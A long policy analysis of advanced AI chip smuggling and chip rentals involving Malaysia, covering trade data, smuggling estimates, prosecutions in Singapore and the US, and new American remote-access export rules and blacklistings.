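The best public evidence on arrivals comes from Taiwan, where factories build many of the world's AI servers. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. SemiMedia's *Malaysia becomes critical node in global AI GPU supply chain* (2025) reports $2.74 billion for April and $6.45 billion for the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. SemiMedia calls these goods GPUs, but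 its totals fit the "computer systems" series, so they probably include some ordinary computers. At April's rate, hardware worth as much as both seizures combined arrived from Taiwan every seven hours.

Most of that hardware may have stayed in Malaysian data centres. Researchers can look for hardware that moved on by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz interprets the gap as a possible sign of smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis published in September 2026.

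That reading makes sense because China doesn't enforce American export controls. An importer in Shenzhen has little reason to hide a server from Chinese customs, while the sender in Malaysia has a strong reason to mislabel it. Malaysian customs says both cargoes it seized in 2026 were mislabelled in this way.

The gap could also have innocent explanations. Statisticians normally leave out goods that only pass through a country, so Malaysia might not record even an honestly declared transit shipment. China generally records imports by where they were made, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures as Malaysian and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. Many of the servers may also have held no controlled chips. But smuggling could also be larger than the gap, which misses chips that entered China under another description or from another country.

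If the whole gap were smuggling, it would average about $1.6 billion a year. The two seizures, worth about $25 million, would be 1.6% of that.

### How many chips reach China illegally?

The most recent full estimate is *Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 (90% range 211,000 to 1.09 million), including 280,000 in 2025 alone (range 110,000 to 751,000). Because chips differ so much in speed, Epoch AI also converts them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. The two-year total is 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly a third of all China's AI computing power.

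Epoch AI reached these numbers in two ways. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing or been diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never got to China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer.

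The two methods gave reasonably close medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Both depend on press investigations and probably count some of the same chips, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Averaging the two results also makes the final range narrower than either method gives alone.

The largest uncertainty by far is what share of smuggling becomes known. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same known cases would imply a total eight times larger at 10% than at 80%.

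Two later reports would move the estimate in opposite directions. About 111,000 of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list are chips that Nvidia couldn't find when it audited Megaspeed, which denies smuggling. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of them. He also cites a report that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange the movement of about 240,000 banned chips into China, based on two people who know her. If that is right, her network accounts for more than half of Epoch AI's median count for all smugglers.

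CNAS (2025), an older estimate by an American think tank, is now mainly of historical interest. It combined press reports with 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI used much of the same method and estimated 169,000 for the same year.

Counting only documented shipments gives a far smaller number. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched trade records for restricted Nvidia chips sent to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, roughly half the value of the two cargoes seized in Kuala Lumpur. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the traffic. Its search could only find shipments whose paperwork gave the chip's real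 name, which careful smugglers would leave out.

### The Singapore fraud case

The largest set of prosecutions involving Malaysia is in Singapore, where police acted on an anonymous tip-off about servers going to Malaysia. Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 and a fourth person in April 2026, by which time police were investigating 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). By mid-November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies.

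Three of the accused ran the Aperia Group, a Singapore cloud-computing business. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). The fourth, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that his own company would keep its servers and lease them out. The servers went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia, according to preliminary findings reported in Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). Where they went next is still not public.

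AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports the newest charges, which prosecutors brought on 13 November 2026 against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. That is nine times the number Malaysian customs seized in 2026, but police haven't said whether these servers went to Malaysia. Shi faces one money laundering charge for each transaction, on the theory that the servers were themselves the proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

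Singapore's prosecutors have avoided the problem that section 12 creates in Malaysia, because they have to prove that the buyers lied to their suppliers about who would use the servers, but not that the chips reached China or had any link to weapons. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Police have also blocked the sale of a house worth S$55 million (about US$43 million), on which Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, allegedly spent more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds. Grunewald notes that Wei has pleaded not guilty, and The Edge Singapore quotes a company statement denying the allegations. The court had not reached a verdict by mid-November 2026, 21 months after the first charges.

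### The American cases

In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in the El Monte case, which concerns shipments by the company ALX Solutions. Reuters mentioned the case again in June 2026, in the story that The Standard carried, and still referred only to the charges.

Three months after the El Monte case, the US Justice Department announced another, accusing four people of using a Florida company, Janford Realtor, to send chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

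The servers in the biggest American case went mainly through Thailand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and others with diverting servers worth about $2.5 billion, a hundred times the value of the two Malaysian seizures. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. Prosecutors state in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest they think at least half of the $2.5 billion total did, according to Epoch AI.

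The chip counts in this table are Epoch AI's:

| Case | Chips allegedly diverted | Alleged route | First charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia | About 10,000 H100s | Singapore, then Malaysia | February 2025 |
| Li Ming | About 5,600 H100s | Singapore, then Malaysia | February 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s | California to China through Malaysia and Singapore | August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | United States to China through Malaysia and Thailand | November 2025 |
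| Super Micro | About 80,000, half of them B200s | Thailand, then China | March 2026 |

Most of these figures are allegations that no court has tested. One exception among the American cases on Epoch AI's list is the Hao Global case, where a plea deal supports the figure of 1,776 H100s.

The four cases with a Malaysian leg involve 17,600 chips, about 11% of the roughly 157,000 chips in all the cases Epoch AI lists. Including the 50,000 disputed Megaspeed chips raises Malaysia's share to 43%. These figures cover only detected smuggling, and Malaysia's share of the rest could be quite different, but they are the best available basis for guessing how much of the traffic goes through the country.

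### A worked comparison

The comparison needs five assumptions:

1. Each seized server held eight chips. Customs hasn't disclosed the number, but eight is the usual design.
2. All the chips were above Malaysia's thresholds and on their way to China. Customs has confirmed neither.
3. The June and October cargoes were the whole year's seizures. Customs has mentioned other cases but hasn't described them.
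4. Smugglers moved as many chips in 2026 as in 2025.
5. Between 10% and 40% of smuggled chips went through Malaysia, in line with the shares above.

The June cargo then held 72 × 8 = 576 chips and the October cargo 30 × 8 = 240, for a total of 816. The table gives those 816 chips as a percentage of a year's smuggling:

| Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 | Share of all chips smuggled to China | Share of Malaysian traffic, if Malaysia carried 40% | Share of Malaysian traffic, if Malaysia carried 10% |
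|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 110,000 chips | 0.7% | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| Median: 280,000 chips | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| High: 751,000 chips | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

An estimate based on the trade gap between China and Malaysia, which doesn't depend on Epoch AI's model of the black market, is 1.6%, within the range in the median row.

The fourth assumption is probably the weakest. The United States began allowing H200 sales to China in December 2025, which should have reduced demand for smuggled chips. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November 2026, so much of the demand probably remained unmet. The prosecutions may also have deterred some suppliers.

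Errors in the first assumption matter less. If each server held four chips, every percentage would halve. The result would hardly change if the October servers held B200s, which are about 2.3 times as fast as H100s. The two cargoes would then come to roughly 1,120 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of Epoch AI's median for 2025 on the same measure.

### Why don't seizures give a detection rate?

A detection rate is the number of smuggled chips that officers catch divided by the number that smugglers send. Customs knows only how many it catches, so the percentages in the table rely on an estimate of how many are sent and can be no more accurate than that estimate.

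Epoch AI's 25% also doesn't apply to the airport, because it is the share of smuggling that ever becomes known, including deals that investigators reconstruct from bank records years after the chips have gone. Once the police catch a repeat offender, they can often uncover a long run of earlier shipments. Stopping a crate before it flies is much harder, so customs must intercept a smaller share than eventually comes to light.

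For the same reason, a rise in seizures could mean better enforcement, more smuggling, or both. Suppose officers at Kuala Lumpur catch two of 100 smuggled consignments one year and four consignments the next. They may have doubled their success rate against the same traffic, or traffic may have doubled to 200 consignments while they kept catching 2%. They may also have caught 3% of about 133. A fall in seizures could mean that smugglers had given up on the airport or that they had learned how to get past the officers.

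Malaysia announced no seizures of AI chips in 2025 and two in 2026. Better enforcement partly explains the increase, because officers had little legal basis for stopping servers containing these chips before July 2025. It is unknown whether the traffic also grew.

If customs published how many consignments it opens, outsiders could tell whether it was finding more servers because it was searching more. Opening a random sample of crates labelled as electronic components would be more useful. If one in 500 contained AI servers, customs could estimate how many of the others did. Searches based on tips or suspicious companies can't support such an estimate, because officers pick that cargo for being unlike the rest.

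### Has the rule pushed smugglers to other countries?

Sceptics of export controls often argue that a control in one country just moves the traffic to neighbouring countries, so chips that once went through Kuala Lumpur would now go through Bangkok or Hanoi. This is plausible, because a smuggler needs little more than a company, a forwarder and a warehouse, which can be found in most of the region.

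So far, the evidence doesn't show that Malaysia's permit rule pushed the trade onto other routes, which were already in use before the rule. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) traced small shipments of A100s from a Vietnamese company to China in July and October 2024. C4ADS's records of Vietnamese and Indian shipments begin in 2023. The largest known flow through Thailand, $510 million of Super Micro servers, reached China in the spring of 2025, at least six weeks before Malaysia's rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused it.

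The Malaysian route did not close either. If customs is right about the cargoes it seized in 2026, smugglers were still willing to risk tens of millions of dollars of hardware at Kuala Lumpur airport a year after the rule began. In November 2026, WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found Chinese companies offering restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers through Hong Kong. At least one of the companies said it had sourced its chips from Malaysia. A seller's claim is weak evidence that the chips exist, but it suggests that Malaysia was still a believable source.

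Smugglers may not have had much reason to leave Malaysia. Someone who disguises a server as components and never contacts the ministry isn't burdened by the 30-day notice. The rule affects that person only if officers open the crate, and customs first announced that it had done so on 26 June 2026. Any large shift to other countries would probably have started after that date, and little of the public evidence on routes is that recent. The trade gap that Juniewicz found can't show such a shift because it is a single total for two years, about 18 months of which came before the rule.

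A proper test would compare China's monthly server imports from Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Indonesia before and after July 2025, and again after June 2026. If imports from Malaysia fell while imports from the others rose by a similar amount, the most likely explanation would be that the trade had moved to those countries. But other changes could produce the same pattern, including the arrests in Singapore and the American licensing rules of November 2026, which cover Malaysia and four other countries.

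If smuggling shifts from Malaysia to Thailand, it may also become harder to hide. Malaysia imports so many servers for its own data centres that a diverted batch is hard to notice. Thailand is a smaller market, so very large orders are much harder to explain. Grunewald points out that the servers OBON reportedly received would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre power, in a country that has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

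## Can Chinese companies use restricted chips in Malaysia without breaking the rule?

Yes, because Malaysia's permit rule applies when chips leave the country or pass through it. A Chinese company can therefore rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without anyone needing a permit. American law has restricted large rentals of this kind since 19 November 2026, under a separate control with its own licence.

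### What Malaysia doesn't ask importers and data centres

Malaysia doesn't require a permit or licence to import AI chips, MITI confirmed on 13 November 2026 (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed*). The importer still files a customs declaration, but its tariff codes don't distinguish advanced AI chips from much weaker ones. The importer may also be a tenant rather than the data centre's owner, running its own servers in a rented hall, as MITI said Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate does.

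Malaysian regulations also don't require data centres to disclose their end users, the companies whose programs actually run on the machines, according to Teoh.

This leaves the government short of basic information. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips, because "we don't even know who are importing these chips" (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). MITI visits data centres as part of its regular monitoring, but while inspectors can count the servers, they can't tell who is logged in to them by looking at the racks.

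### How a rental works

Suppose a software company in Hangzhou wants 400 Nvidia H100s for three months to train an AI model. It can't buy them without an American licence, and setting up a Malaysian subsidiary wouldn't help, because the licence requirement follows Chinese-owned companies abroad. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains. So the company rents:

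1. A cloud company in Johor buys 50 servers with eight H100s each, imports them and installs them in a data centre.
2. The Hangzhou company signs a contract for three months' use of the chips, and the cloud company gives it accounts and passwords.
3. Its engineers send their training data over the internet or fly in with it on hard drives.
4. They log in from Hangzhou, load their software and start the training run. The chips in Johor do the calculations.
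5. The engineers download the finished model, which is a very large file of numbers. The cloud company then clears its storage and rents the chips to its next customer.

None of these steps is an export under the STA, because nobody takes a server out of Malaysia or loads one onto an aircraft. The servers are not in transit or being transhipped either, since they were brought to Malaysia to stay there. The trained model leaves the country, but Annex I of MITI's directive lists only chips and equipment, so it doesn't cover the model or an ordinary hard drive that carries it. The cloud company therefore has no reason to send MITI an assessment form.

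Malaysia's permit rule would apply if a company later sold its servers to a buyer in Dubai or moved them to a sister site in Thailand, but not if it moved them to another data centre in Johor. American law is stricter because it also covers transfers within a country, so handing the servers to a Chinese-owned tenant in the same building could require an American licence.

### The 2025 inquiry

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. The Malaysian government responded that it was verifying the reports (*Malaysia is verifying media reports*, Agence France-Presse in Fortune, 2025).

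On 18 June MITI said it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken a Malaysian law or regulation. It said data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions", but that it was illegal for anyone to circumvent export controls. The ministry offered to help other governments monitor trade in goods under their export controls. China's foreign ministry said it told Chinese firms to follow local law and opposed any attempt to coerce other countries into restricting cooperation with China.

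The Straits Times later reported that the inquiry had found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips. MITI doesn't appear to have published its findings, so it isn't clear which data centres officials visited or whether they confirmed that the engineers had trained a model. Renting servers that stay where they are isn't trade in chips, so the newspaper's account could be entirely accurate even if the inquiry's reported conclusion is correct.

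MITI issued the permit rule less than four weeks after that statement, but the rule wouldn't have changed the outcome because the engineers reportedly planned to leave with models, not servers.

### How much of Malaysia's capacity serves China?

About half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to "industry stakeholders" whom Teoh cited in November 2026. The estimate is weak because these sources are unnamed and no public data can confirm it, as data centres don't have to say who uses them. "Serves the Chinese market" could also mean several things, from training AI models for a company in Beijing to hosting a Chinese shopping app for customers in Jakarta.

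Even so, a small part of that capacity could run far more chips than the two cargoes seized at Kuala Lumpur airport would have held. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so half of the 1.4 gigawatts, or 700 megawatts, could run about 470,000 of them. Much of the capacity surely runs ordinary computing instead. But if only a tenth ran H100s, that would be about 47,000 chips, more than 50 times as many as in the two cargoes, assuming eight chips per server.

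The 1.4-gigawatt figure probably refers to data centres already running. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, reports that 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centres were operating in November. All 117 could eventually draw about 23.5 gigawatts, nearly 17 times the 1.4-gigawatt figure, according to Johari in Mustaffa (2026), *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*.

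Mustaffa also quotes a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, who said operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity and reserved half the capacity for Chinese clients. This is weak support for the first estimate because it concerns future capacity and comes from one unnamed person describing how such deals can work.

According to Teoh, Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer and to provide some information about their customers. The report gives no source for the 49% figure, and Nvidia doesn't seem to have published such a rule. It is also unclear whether the limit applies to revenue, chips or contracts. The limit presumably wouldn't apply to companies that aren't Nvidia cloud partners.

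If the cap exists, it limits each partner's mix of customers more than the total computing power Chinese companies can rent. A partner with 1,000 chips could rent 490 to Chinese customers. If it bought another 1,000 and found other customers for 510 of them, it could rent 490 more to Chinese customers.

The New York Times has reported one large arrangement of this kind, in which Megaspeed's Malaysian arm ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Tan's story on the blacklisted firms mentions it.

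### What does American law say about remote access?

Until November 2026, American export controls generally didn't stop a foreign data centre from renting chips to a Chinese company. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and repeated this in 2014 (Wiley law firm, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). On that view, a customer who logs in uses a machine, but nobody has sent them a controlled item.

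The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this position with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", so it already binds companies while the bureau takes comments and considers changes. The comment period runs to 19 January 2027.

The rule controls the hardware. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and it can also apply long after the chips arrive if the data centre takes on such customers. BIS will judge applications case by case.

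"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is the same measure of chip performance that Malaysia uses in Annex I, but here BIS adds the chips together. Using the TPP figures for Nvidia's main data-centre chips, the threshold works out as follows:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Eight-chip servers |
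|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

The Hangzhou company's 400 H100s come to about 6.3 million, so the rental would still need no licence on this ground, as long as the data centre's other Chinese customers didn't push the total over the limit. Renting 400 B200s would need a licence, because they come to 14.4 million.

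A customer might try to stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of several sites. BIS anticipated this and counts "linked data centres" as one, meaning sites whose networks let them share work and data as a single system. Training one large model across several sites would require much the same kind of link, so it would be easier to get around the threshold by running many smaller, separate jobs, which don't need one.

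Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also calls BIS's claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". The firm's doubt is understandable given what BIS said in 2009 and 2014.

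The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. This exemption could matter a good deal in Malaysia, where data centres also host social media and e-commerce services, as Mustaffa's industry sources pointed out. A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the shipment is reported to BIS.

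Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS clearer authority over the rental itself. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, eeNews Europe reported. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). It doesn't appear to have become law by early December.

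The bill wouldn't ban rentals outright. In an example from Senator McCormick's office (2025), a Chinese firm wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre, and the Commerce Department can require a licence if it decides the access would endanger national security. IAPS, a research institute that supports the bill, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

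Two members of the House introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). In November, lawmakers were also pushing to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill, according to Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (2026).

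Malaysia's permit rule doesn't require data centres to follow any of this, but Johari said on 18 November that they should comply with the new American restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). His ministry was also asking Washington to clarify how the restrictions apply to data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

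### Is it a loophole or legitimate trade?

Critics call this a loophole because the American controls are meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers, and a model trained in Johor works just as well in Hangzhou as one trained there. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act, complained of adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". The campaign group FDD Action calls the gap dangerous in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). BIS argues in its rule that rented chips can be used to train models that support weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks.

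Rentals could also provide cover for smuggling. A company can plausibly explain a very large order of servers by saying it will rent them out. If it later ships some of them abroad, Malaysia's rule applies, but officials with no record of the original import may never notice that the servers are gone.

On the other hand, renting computers to foreigners is an ordinary business that American regulators had allowed for nearly two decades. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) points out that cloud companies built their compliance systems on that understanding. The United States still treats much of the business as harmless, since it exempts recommender systems and allows smaller rentals without a licence.

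Malaysia also has a lot of money at stake. Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia wouldn't accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking about factories, not rentals, but Malaysia is probably reluctant to turn away Chinese business in both.

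The best security argument for rentals is that the hardware stays where someone can monitor it. A cloud company can check its customer's identity, keep records of use and cut off access the same day if the US government objects. Nobody can do that with a server smuggled into Shenzhen, which its owner can use for years or resell to a military laboratory. Cutting off rentals might also increase demand for smuggled chips.

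That argument is sound, but it depends on someone monitoring the customers. In Malaysia this has mostly been left to the cloud companies, which earn money from the customers they are supposed to check. Even a careful operator may know only who signed the contract, not what the finished model will do. The American rule now requires data centres to investigate their customers' ownership, which should help with the larger rentals. The list of importers that Malaysia has requested would help officials find the servers, but they would still have to ask the data centres who was using them.

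## How has the United States responded since the rule began?

For 16 months after Malaysia's permit rule began, American suppliers could still send most advanced AI chips to Malaysia without a licence. That ended on 19 November 2026, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, unless the chips were going to an American-owned company. Four days later, BIS blacklisted Speedmatrix, which runs Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres. American officials haven't publicly linked either decision to the servers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport.

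### What did Malaysia promise in the October 2025 trade agreement?

In July 2025, BIS was reported to be drafting restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, but they didn't become a rule that year. Malaysia's permit rule may have contributed to the delay, since MITI issued it ten days after the report, but the US government never explained why. The tariff talks continued, and on 26 October 2025 President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur.

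In the agreement's article on export controls, Malaysia agrees to work with the United States on controlling sensitive technology, to align itself with America's unilateral export controls, and to keep Malaysian companies from undermining them. It also agrees to help restrict dealings with companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties that cannot be sent controlled American goods without a licence.

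If these terms were binding, they would go well beyond the permit rule. Malaysia copied the American performance thresholds into its own directive in July 2025, but it didn't promise to follow later American changes. A duty to align would arguably require it to follow them.

But the agreement doesn't appear to be in force. It takes effect only after both governments confirm in writing that they have completed their domestic procedures, and no such exchange seems to have become public by early December 2026. Much of the original bargain also disappeared in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's country tariffs didn't authorise them. MITI's statements suggest that it doesn't consider itself bound. On 13 November 2026 it said that Malaysia did not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, AsiaOne reported, which is nearly the opposite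 of what the agreement would require.

### The January 2026 policy on sales to China

In January 2026 the United States made it easier to sell some advanced chips directly to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to export them. Since 15 January it has judged applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,832, qualifies for case-by-case review, but the newer B200, with a TPP of 36,000, doesn't.

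The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the sale to China must not delay American orders.
- Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the exporter has sold for use in the United States. A company that had sold 400,000 H200s to American users could send China up to 200,000.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips on American soil before each shipment.
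- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, including any who would use the chips remotely.

The testing requirement also helps the US government collect money. Most of these chips come from Taiwan and have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China. On 14 January, the White House announced a 25% tariff on imported chips in this performance range. Chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses are exempt.

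The new policy doesn't help anyone who already has H200s in Malaysia, because it covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse re-exports from third countries. A data-centre company in Johor that wanted to sell its used H200s to a buyer in Shenzhen would be unlikely to get an American licence, and without one it couldn't complete its application for a Malaysian permit. A Chinese company also can't use the policy to order chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia, because the subsidiary's Chinese ownership would disqualify it.

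The policy still appears to be in effect, since Morrison Foerster's account of the November rule doesn't list it among the main changes. Grunewald counts about 40,000 H200s sold under the policy, but those sales probably reduced demand for smuggled H200s only a little, and the policy did nothing for buyers who wanted B200s.

### What are Megaspeed and Speedmatrix alleged to have done?

Megaspeed International is a cloud-computing company based in Singapore. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, has an office in Iskandar Puteri, Johor, and rents space in other companies' data centres. According to Tan, MITI says Speedmatrix brings its own servers and AI chips into Malaysia.

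Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) includes two allegations against the companies, which reports often conflate. One is that Megaspeed supplied Nvidia chips to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve Chinese customers. The other is that the companies sent chips on from Malaysia to China, in breach of American controls.

Renting computing power to Chinese customers needs no Malaysian permit and was generally allowed under American law until November 2026, but sending the chips to China without an American licence was illegal throughout. Doing so after 14 July 2025 might also have broken Malaysian law, though prosecutors would still face the dispute about what a shipper has to know before it must give notice.

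The public evidence for physical diversion is mixed. Nvidia says it has identified "substantially" all the chips missing from its audit of Megaspeed, while the report that 240,000 chips were moved into China relies on two people. No public account shows how many of these chips, if any, passed through Malaysia.

The American government described its own investigation in a joint statement on 17 November. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the US Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

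The two departments didn't say how many chips they were looking for or what they had found, and no criminal charges against Megaspeed seem to have become public. They issued the statement partly to correct "inaccurate information" in the press. The New York Times reported on 9 November that the Commerce Department stopped its inquiry and passed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted investigators and cited approval from senior Commerce officials. The Commerce Department denied that those officials had interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia, according to 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*.

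Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month before the permit rule began, so much of the alleged diversion may have happened while Malaysia had no specific control on the chips. Megaspeed could still have bought chips from resellers afterwards, or moved chips it already had.

Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. On 12 November it said it had cooperated with American inspections and took export control laws seriously, according to a report listed beside The Star's *Miti says it has never cleared Megaspeed or subsidiary Speedmatrix* (2026). Three days later it told the Associated Press that Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and had no remaining role, 黃 reported. It also told the AP that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to 黃. The company has also said there is no verifiable evidence for the press reports.

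### How did Malaysia's position change?

The case became a political crisis over the weekend of 7 November 2026, and Malaysian ministers had to respond within days.

On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no evidence and no formal foreign request. Three days later MITI said it had never cleared the company and was checking with customs for unlawful re-exports.

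The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since officials can check customs records without opening a criminal investigation. But Johari had implied that Malaysia was waiting for someone else to produce evidence or ask for help, whereas MITI now promised independent checks under Malaysian law. Teoh reported that on the same day Anwar said there "has not been any indication" that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia. Anwar had no completed customs review to rely on, so he can only have meant that nobody had yet shown him any evidence.

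Johari said Malaysia would also help with any formal request from abroad to investigate the company, according to The Star's *Malaysia open to formal request to probe Speedmatrix, says Johari* (2026). The lack of such a request may not mean that Washington had little to share. Singapore had worked with American agents on the case, yet its authorities said on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during Singapore's own 2025 inquiry.

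The day after MITI's statement, the home minister disclosed that police had begun a wider inquiry into chip diversion in April 2025. Neither that inquiry nor the customs check on Speedmatrix had produced a public finding by early December.

### The blacklisting of Speedmatrix

On 23 November BIS filed a notice adding seven companies to the Entity List, with publication set for 25 November. The notice, which Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes at length, groups them by country:

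| Country in the notice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Malaysia | Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd, MSFusion Sdn Bhd, PT Megaspeed International |
| Singapore | Megaspeed International Pte Ltd, Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited, Swiftdata Pte Ltd |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) Co Ltd |

The Star's *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list* (2026) reports that MITI counts only two Malaysian companies among those added, Speedmatrix and MSFusion. The third company that BIS listed under Malaysia is probably Indonesian, because its name includes "PT", the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. BIS may have listed it under Malaysia because of an address there, or by mistake.

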